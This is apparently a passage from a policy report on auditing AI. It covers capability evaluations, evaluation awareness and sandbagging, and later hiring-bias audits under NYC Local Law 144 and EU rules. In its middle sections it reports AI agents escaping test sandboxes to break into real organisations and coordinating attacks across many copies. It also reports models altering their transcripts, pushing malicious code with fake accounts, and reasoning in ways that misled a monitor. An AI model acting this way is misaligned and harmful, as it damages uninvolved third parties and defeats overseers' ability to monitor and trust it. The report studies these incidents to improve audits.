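An auditor can rule out a swap of the weights by checking that the hashes of the tested and released weights match. If they differ, she needs a new test. Suppose she gives the invented developer's released version the same 100 tasks and it scores 44%, solving 10 tasks that the older version failed and failing 4 that the older version solved. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so she can't be confident that the model has improved. But she can't rely on the old result either, because the 95% interval around 44% reaches about 54%, which is above the threshold for extra safeguards.

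Repeating every test after every small update would be wasteful. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. A developer can also state in advance which later models a finding covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic did this in 2025 when it argued that its assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. This saves work, but someone other than the developer should check that each new model falls within the scope.

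Testing a model without the tools customers have understates its capabilities, while testing it without safeguards overstates the danger of the public product, sometimes greatly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems during a hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when staff added the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. An auditor should ask for results both with and without safeguards. The results without them matter if someone steals the weights or gets past the protections, or if the company's own staff run the model unprotected.

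### The tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI made that measurement after a serious accident in July 2026, when it was running ExploitGym, the public cyber test, on many copies of several models. The copies were supposed to work alone and offline, but they exploited flaws in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI found several causes. During training, the main model involved had become more inclined to cheat, and the test ran without the safeguards that protect public products. The company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, did not cover these tests. Faulty tasks also contributed, so a badly built test can cause harm as well as distort a score. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed with one another.

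Staff also missed warnings. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 copies had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Together, the copies reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so tests of single copies would have underestimated what they could do as a group.

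A simple calculation shows how large this error can be. Suppose that each copy has a 0.1% chance of discovering a crucial step. In 30 separate attempts, the chance that any copy discovers it is about 3%. With 1,200 copies it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1200 ≈ 0.70

and the copy that succeeds can tell the others. The true figure could be lower, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. An auditor should ask how many copies run at once and whether they can share information. If the developer claims that they can't, she should ask for evidence.

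OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that had built the test environment. The models had internet access, despite instructions stating that they did not. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publication, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

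That first review missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

AISI's accident was different because AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The model then tried and failed to get harmful code into a real software project. Correct configuration would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but AISI also needed to supervise the model more closely.

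Both companies have since tightened their rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and has added tests for the behaviour that earlier tests missed.

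### The safety of testing as part of the audit

These tests were supposed to measure a danger, but they exposed other organisations to it. That was the most important thing that happened, and an auditor who read only the scores would have missed it. Under the Illinois law, an auditor might be able to examine test environments through the framework's sections on internal use and the security of unreleased models, but only to the extent that the developer had made specific commitments there. A better rule would name testing explicitly.

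The auditor could then check whether staff had confirmed that the test was isolated before starting it, whether someone was watching while it ran, and who had the authority to stop it. She should also check where the company stored the records. METR found that the models had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The alterations were small, but an auditor who relies on transcripts as evidence needs copies that the model could not change.

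Outside evaluators need similar checks, since Anthropic's incidents began in a partner's test environment. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking third parties. This is reassuring, though METR was reviewing its own work.

Stricter rules could make tests less realistic. A model may fail at a task without internet access that it could complete with a search engine, so a complete ban on access would hide some abilities. Anthropic wants the industry to discuss how to weigh realism against the risk. An audit rule could allow internet access if the evaluator gives a written reason and supervises the test more closely. This would cost small evaluators more, but without it, people who never agreed to take part would bear the risk.

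Investigations after an accident also need better terms. METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI, apart from free use of the models, but OpenAI set the dates it could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that companies would be discouraged from inviting outsiders, though it stands by its conclusions. It now wants investigations to find the root cause of an incident and judge whether the planned fixes would address it, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Its agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It provides an initial eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and permission for staff to share confidential information.

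### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers have noticed it since at least 2024, when Claude 3 Opus wrote during a test that someone might be checking whether it was paying attention. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes later work showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified the precise purpose of a behavioural test.

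A model's awareness that it is being tested can increase during training. In an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that awareness the model put into words rose from 20% to 80%, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to compare the two models, but they are a good reason to measure awareness in the finished model rather than an early version.

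Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly. They gave each model transcripts of tests and of real use, 746 in all, and asked questions such as whether the exchange came from an evaluation. They calculated the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best.

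The study measures how well models recognise tests when asked, which is probably better than they do unprompted. It also assumes they answer honestly. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. Which model had produced a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, enough to change the ranking of the models being compared. An auditor should therefore check where the comparison transcripts came from before relying on an awareness score.

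Even 0.89 is far from perfect recognition. A model that correctly labelled 80% of tests and wrongly labelled 20% of real exchanges as tests would score about 0.88 under common statistical assumptions. If it held back whenever it labelled an exchange as a test, it would also hold back in a fifth of its ordinary work, where customers might notice, and would perform normally in a fifth of the tests. But it may recognise the same test on every run, so running 20 different tests would be more informative than running one test 100 times, which might not produce any normal results.

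### What a low score can still show

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it. It might try harder, as students usually do in exams. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, requires both a tendency to hold back and a reason to do so. Awareness alone therefore doesn't show that the invented developer's model could have scored more than 38%, but it does mean that the auditor can't assume the model performed as well as it could.

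A model's awareness that it is being tested, like poor prompting, weakens a finding that the model is below a capability threshold much more than a finding that it is above one, because a model can hide a skill more easily than it can fake one.

Harmless tasks can help an auditor look for underperformance. Suppose that biologists write 100 harmless laboratory tasks that they find as difficult as the 100 dangerous ones. The version of the model that doesn't refuse scores 70% on the harmless tasks and 47% on the dangerous ones. The 23-point difference is about 3.4 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the model may simply know less about dangerous biology because the company removed it from the training data. A large jump in the score on the dangerous tasks after very little extra training would suggest that the model already had the ability, while a slow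 rise would suggest that it was learning.

Results about behaviour are harder to interpret, as the later work on Mythos 5 shows. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in replays of AISI's incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A low rate of harmful actions is consistent with both explanations.

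Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped if they had believed real people were at risk. Researchers can test this by changing the evidence in a transcript and running the model again from that point. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, clearer signs that the target was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often after researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An auditor should ask for experiments like these whenever a developer excuses bad behaviour in a test by saying the model thought it was only a test.

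### The comparison with Volkswagen

A model that behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation would create a problem similar to one found in Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars used their full pollution controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Comparing a model's test results with its behaviour in monitored use would be a similar remedy.

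The comparison fails on intent because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to deceive regulators, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. A model's awareness that it is being tested is therefore not evidence of fraud. A developer that knew its model behaved differently in tests and hid this from an auditor would be much closer to Volkswagen. Ruling out such deception with very high confidence would require AAL-4 access, which isn't yet feasible.

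Testing in real use is also easier for cars than for AI models. Every journey produces measurable exhaust, but very few people ask a model to help build a biological weapon, and nobody should let them continue just to measure its performance. Auditors can learn more from monitored use about common behaviour, such as how often a model cheats or goes beyond its instructions. If a model exceeded its permissions in 1 of 1,000 test runs but in 1 of 100 similar tasks for customers, the auditor would have good reason to distrust the test. Finding the same rate in both would be reassuring, but only about behaviour that the monitors could detect.

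### Using signs of recognition as evidence

Audits may still be useful if models can recognise tests, because auditors can examine signs of recognition as evidence. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a model often writes out its reasoning, where these signs can appear. Li and colleagues recommend reporting test awareness beside each safety result, and an audit rule could require this.

The auditor could separate the results by whether the model showed signs of recognising the test. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 40 of 1,000 runs, or 4%. In 800 of those runs it showed signs of recognising the test, and it took the harmful action in 16 of them, or 2%. In the other 200 it took the action 24 times, or 12%. The 12% rate may be a better guide to real use, and a developer that reported only the overall 4% would omit something important. The two groups of runs could differ in other ways, though,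 so the auditor would also want the developer to make the test more realistic and see whether the rate rose.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can change the signals associated with awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Opus 4.7, in which doing so changed behaviour that matters for safety. If a model behaves worse when those signals are suppressed, its good test results probably depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

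The reply is persuasive when there are visible signs that a model recognised the test, but the absence of such signs proves little. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real organisations because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written. It also found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Auditors should therefore compare a model's explanations with its actions and with records from outside the model. If they still can't tell whether the model recognised the test, they should report that its low score doesn't establish safety, even if they have no evidence that it is dangerous.

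## How audits of individual decisions work

An audit of a dangerous-capability evaluation usually concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. Auditors have more experience with a simpler task, checking decisions that software has already made about people. These audits look for decision-level harm, which comes from one automated decision and falls on a person an investigator could name, such as an applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejects.

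New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The audits its law requires are the best-documented examples of this kind.

### What New York's law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in January 2023, and the city began enforcing it that July. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement when screening people for jobs or promotions in the city. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way.

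An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't keep a list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool, but the employer is responsible for making sure the audit was done.

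Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants in each group. It must also publish a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

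### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

28% / 40% = 0.70

The software therefore selected women 70% as often as men. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline of US federal agencies, a ratio below 80% is generally evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The software would have had to select 32 women to reach 80%. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

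Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can comply by publishing its ratio, whether that is 0.70 or 0.10. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination claims based on unequal outcomes, while New York State wrote such claims into its own law that December, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

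A pass mark would give the audit a consequence, but a simple cutoff would be unreliable for small groups. In one of the city's own worked examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. This removes a noisy figure but hides how the tool treats the smallest groups. It would be better to publish every ratio with an uncertainty interval and require employers to explain any low ratio that is unlikely to be due to chance.

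An impact ratio can also miss a real difference. If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring differences across the whole range of scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

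### What makes such an audit possible

An auditor can do these calculations because hiring usually provides five things:

1. A bounded set of similar decisions. Applicants for a job go through the same process, which has only a few possible results.
2. Recorded outcomes. The employer has a list of the people the tool selected and rejected.
3. Identifiable people. The auditor can sort applicants into groups if they have given their sex and race.
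4. An agreed metric. Federal agencies were comparing selection rates long before employers used AI.
5. A deployer who controls the use. The employer chooses the tool, sets the cut-off, and can stop using it.

Even in hiring, these conditions hold only roughly. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of published audits contained an impact ratio above 1. The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but auditors had interpreted the rules differently on which groups could count as the most selected.

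### Variations in Europe and Colorado

The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law also address decisions about individuals, but neither copies New York's audit.

| | New York City | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Yearly bias audit | Conformity assessment before sale | Yearly impact assessment | None |
| Who performs it | An independent auditor | The provider, for hiring tools | The company using the system, or its contractor | Nobody |
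| What a bad result means | Nothing under this law | The provider may not sell the system | The company had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Not applicable |
| Status | Enforced since July 2023 | Begins in December 2027 for hiring tools | Repealed before it took effect | Due to begin in January 2027 |

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education or credit scoring, or is a safety component of a regulated product such as a machine. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (normally the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system.

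An outside body takes part in the EU assessment only for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The EU assessment covers much more of a hiring tool than New York's does, but the vendor carries it out. The EU also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which would help a later auditor reconstruct what happened.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies agreed in May to delay them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how well the assessments work.

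Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops both duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must instead make disclosures and keep records when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about a consumer. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026).

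Other states have also preferred notices to audits. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law that will require employers to tell applicants about automated tools from October 2027, but will not require them to test the tools for bias. Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers but does not require audits of hiring software. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

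Notices are easy to provide, but an applicant can't work out an impact ratio from her own rejection. A biased result has legal consequences under the Illinois prohibition, unlike under New York's law, but someone still has to discover the bias. Combining the two laws would be stronger than either alone.

### Employers who decide that the law doesn't apply

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers soon after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

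These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might have had an audit and chosen not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to.

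The main cause is that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Suppose two companies use the same software. One gives its score more weight than anything else, while the other says it gives the score and a manager's opinion equal weight. Only the first needs an audit, and a job seeker can't check whether the second is telling the truth. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes a critic who said companies were avoiding the law by claiming some human involvement. Under the rules, human involvement doesn't exempt a company if the software's output outweighs every other factor, but somebody has to investigate the company to find out whether it does.

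Employers also have a financial reason to interpret the law narrowly. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case could cost much more. Publishing a low ratio could help someone bring such a case. Employers with good results may therefore be more likely to publish, which might explain why 96% of the 386 ratios in the study were above 0.8.

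Audit laws should require a company that claims an exemption to document the claim. New York could make every employer that uses scoring software file a short statement naming the tool, the weight it gives the score, and why it thinks no audit is necessary. Officials could then check a sample. The EU Act partly does this. A provider that considers a system exempt from the high-risk rules, even though its purpose is on the high-risk list, must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. Unrecorded exemptions could also be a problem in Illinois, where frontier developers can decide what counts as a substantial modification.

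### Missing and invented data

Gerchick and colleagues, a team led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the 96% in the earlier study because each audit contains many ratios. The earlier reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 71% of such reports would contain at least one. A single low ratio is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not strong evidence of bias.

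A bigger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example with 40 men and 28 women selected, suppose that another 50 people applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 28/150, or about 19%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 78/150, or 52%. With the men's rate still at 40%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1.30, but the published figure would be 0.70 in every case.

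Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The true number of low ratios is unknown, but the published ratios are clearly less certain than they look.

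Auditors could easily solve part of this problem by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants the software selected, which the city doesn't require. If the software had selected 15 of the 50 in the example, the possible range would narrow to between 0.52 and 0.93, though this still wouldn't show whether the ratio was above 0.8.

Some audits didn't use real applicants. The city allows "test data" when an employer has too few past decisions to analyse, and sets no requirements for its quality. About 16% of the reports used it. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit showed nothing about how the tool scores people. An audit law should at least require auditors to run test data through the actual tool.

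Other auditors pooled real data from several employers, which the city also permits. An employer with an unusually strict cut-off could then publish a reassuring average that mostly describes other companies. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. The ACLU campaigns against bias in hiring, so it has a stake in the issue, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

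### Enforcement that waits for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 report called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to the city's hotline. They also rechecked the published bias audits of 32 companies that the department had already reviewed.

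The hotline misrouted 75% of the test calls, so they never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used.

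The result is good evidence that the department's reviews were too superficial, because both agencies examined the same companies. It doesn't mean that more than half of the companies broke the law, since these 17 were not proven violations and one company could have had several. It also provides no information about employers that published no audit.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. That is weak reassurance, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was responsible, and those who suspect it may not reach the right office. By September 2024 the department had received no complaints about the law, according to Columbia News Service.

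Accounts also differ on how far the department can act without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The law lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations without requiring a complaint first, which supports the Comptroller's view. But it doesn't explicitly give officials the right to inspect an employer's software, which a future audit law should do.

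The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to monitor whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified. Timko and Schmidt's firm performs these bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), though it may spend the extra resources on other laws.

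Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator, and that the regulator keep old and new versions in a public register. They could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool. With a register, officials could see which audits had expired and ask those employers for an explanation, even if no applicant had complained.

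## Whether an audit can capture the total risk of a model

Aggregate model risk, the total expected harm from a model across all its uses, copies and users, may be impossible to measure by checking decisions one at a time. New York's bias auditors work from a list of applicants and the hiring software's result for each, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different purposes.

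### Why a sample of decisions can miss a catastrophe

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision-level audit needs a bounded set of similar decisions with visible outcomes.
2. Much of a frontier model's aggregate risk comes from catastrophic misuse, which is very rare.
3. Catastrophic misuse may involve no single decision that looks wrong.
4. An auditor who samples decisions will usually miss events that are very rare or look harmless.
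5. An audit that samples decisions will therefore miss much of the model's aggregate risk.

The first premise is true of hiring audits but not of chatbot audits. Chatbot conversations have no fixed set of results, and the developer rarely learns what a user did afterwards.

The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that one conversation in 100 million gives someone real help with a serious attack, and that people have a billion conversations with the model in a year. About 10 of them will be harmful. If an auditor reads a million conversations chosen at random, her chance of seeing at least one harmful one is

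1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.01

To raise that chance to 95%, she would have to read about 300 million conversations.

The auditor would also have to recognise the harmful answers, as the third premise assumes. Someone planning an attack could ask 40 ordinary questions about laboratory equipment, cell culture and shipping, spread over six months and several accounts. The auditor could read all 40 answers and reasonably approve each one.

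The second premise is the least certain because it depends on how common and how costly smaller harms are. If each of the 10 harmful conversations has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion. If one conversation in 1,000 also costs somebody $1,000 through bad advice, those losses total another $1 billion. The auditor's sample of a million would contain about 1,000 cases of bad advice, so she could measure that half of the risk quite well if she could find out what the advice cost. The argument is a sound warning against relying on samples alone, but samples are still useful.

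### Five ways that risk adds up

| How the risk adds up | Would a capability evaluation detect it? | Would a decision audit detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many uses of one model | Partly: it shows what the model can do, but not how many people will try | Almost never, if the harm is rare |
| Many small harms | No | Only if the harm is visible in individual cases |
| Many copies acting together | Only if testers run a group of copies | No |
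| The same fault across deployers | Only if a test happens to look for that fault | It may find the fault at one deployer, but not that others share it |
| Small contributions from several developers' models | Only if testers combine the models | No |

A capability evaluation can estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but someone else has to estimate the number of attempts. If a model gives attackers a 5% chance of success per attempt, its evaluation score will be the same whether they make 20 attempts a year and succeed about once, or make 2,000 and succeed about 100 times.

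Many small harms can be large in total and still impossible to find in any one conversation. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot raises a person's yearly risk of serious depression from 2% to 2.1%. Among 10 million heavy users, there would be 10,000 extra cases a year, but nobody could tell which cases the chatbot had caused. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to compare about 315,000 heavy users with 315,000 similar people who didn't use it. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover such effects, which they call "emergent social phenomena" and which include addiction to AI.

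The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed why testers need to run many copies of a model together. An audit of single decisions would probably miss a joint attack like this, because one copy may do no more than pass on a password.

A tolerable error can become a serious one when many deployers share it. If 10 employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent, a qualified applicant has a one in 10 billion chance of being rejected by all of them. If all 10 use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, that chance is 10%. Each employer's impact ratios could be identical in the two cases, so auditing each employer separately would not reveal the difference. A public register of which employers use which tool would at least show the overlap.

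An audit of a single model can miss the risk from an attacker who combines models from several developers. An attack might have three stages, with a different developer's model best at each. If each model has a 90% chance of completing its best stage and a 20% chance of completing each of the others, any one of them has a 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.6%, chance of completing the whole attack. An attacker who uses the best model for each stage has a 0.9^3, or about 73%, chance. All three developers could truthfully report that their own model was unlikely to complete the attack. An evaluator could test for this risk by letting the audited model use its competitors' models as tools.

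### Harms outside the single-incident limit

American audit rules cover only part of this total. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both set thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, and both count only harm "arising from a single incident". If a model helped 40 poisoners who each killed two people, the 80 deaths would not count. The rules also exclude many small harms, such as the 10,000 extra cases of depression, for the same reason.

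Neither text defines "incident", which matters most when the same fault affects many deployers. Suppose unsupervised AI agents use one flaw to steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies. Officials could treat this as one incident costing $2 billion or as 1,000 incidents, each far below the limit. A similar question arose in insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought in court over whether the two plane crashes were one occurrence or two. The answer depended on the wording of each insurer's contract.

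The definitions are narrow in other ways too. If a model gave 100 hospitals the same wrong dose of a drug and 200 patients died, the deaths would probably fall outside both definitions, because neither lists honest mistakes among the conduct it covers. Both also require the model to "materially contribute" to the harm, so each developer in the three-stage attack could argue that its model contributed too little. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives also doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage, so a cyberattack that did $300 million of direct damage and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion would stay below the federal limit.

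Without a limit, a developer might have to plan for every fraud in which someone used its model to write an email, and an auditor would not know where to stop. Other laws also already deal with fraud and medical negligence. But legislators could keep the limit and still count related harms together. Reinsurance contracts often treat all the damage from a storm within 72 hours as one event. An AI law could similarly add up the harm that one model causes through the same flaw or ability within 12 months.

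### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires audits of something close to aggregate risk, though mostly for social media, online shops and search engines. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks" every year, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, minors and public health (Article 34), and take steps to reduce them (Article 35). Many of these risks are sums of small effects, since one misleading video seldom changes an election. Article 37 requires the services to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance at least once a year.

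These audits will soon cover an AI product. The EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect audits of ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the audits will also cover chats that don't search the web.

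The first 19 DSA audit reports came out in late 2024. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, 18 of the 19 services received an adverse or qualified overall opinion. But Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports and found mostly positive opinions on the systemic risk articles, 34 and 35. Only X received negative opinions on these articles, and auditors declined to give an opinion on four other services.

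The faults auditors did find were mostly in more specific duties. A comparison by KPMG, which performs some of these audits, lists systems for reporting illegal content among the recurring problems of the first round. A later KPMG comparison shows that content moderation duties, such as handling users' complaints, drew the most negative opinions in the second round. An auditor can check whether a complaints system works, but there is no agreed measure of how much harm to public debate is too much.

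For systemic risk, auditors mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether a service had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Before launching a new feature likely to have a critical impact, services must also assess its risks. Albert found that at least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not judge whether the company should already have done it for a particular feature. Some services, according to KPMG, left the likelihood and impact of their risks out of their assessments, and nobody can estimate total risk without those figures.

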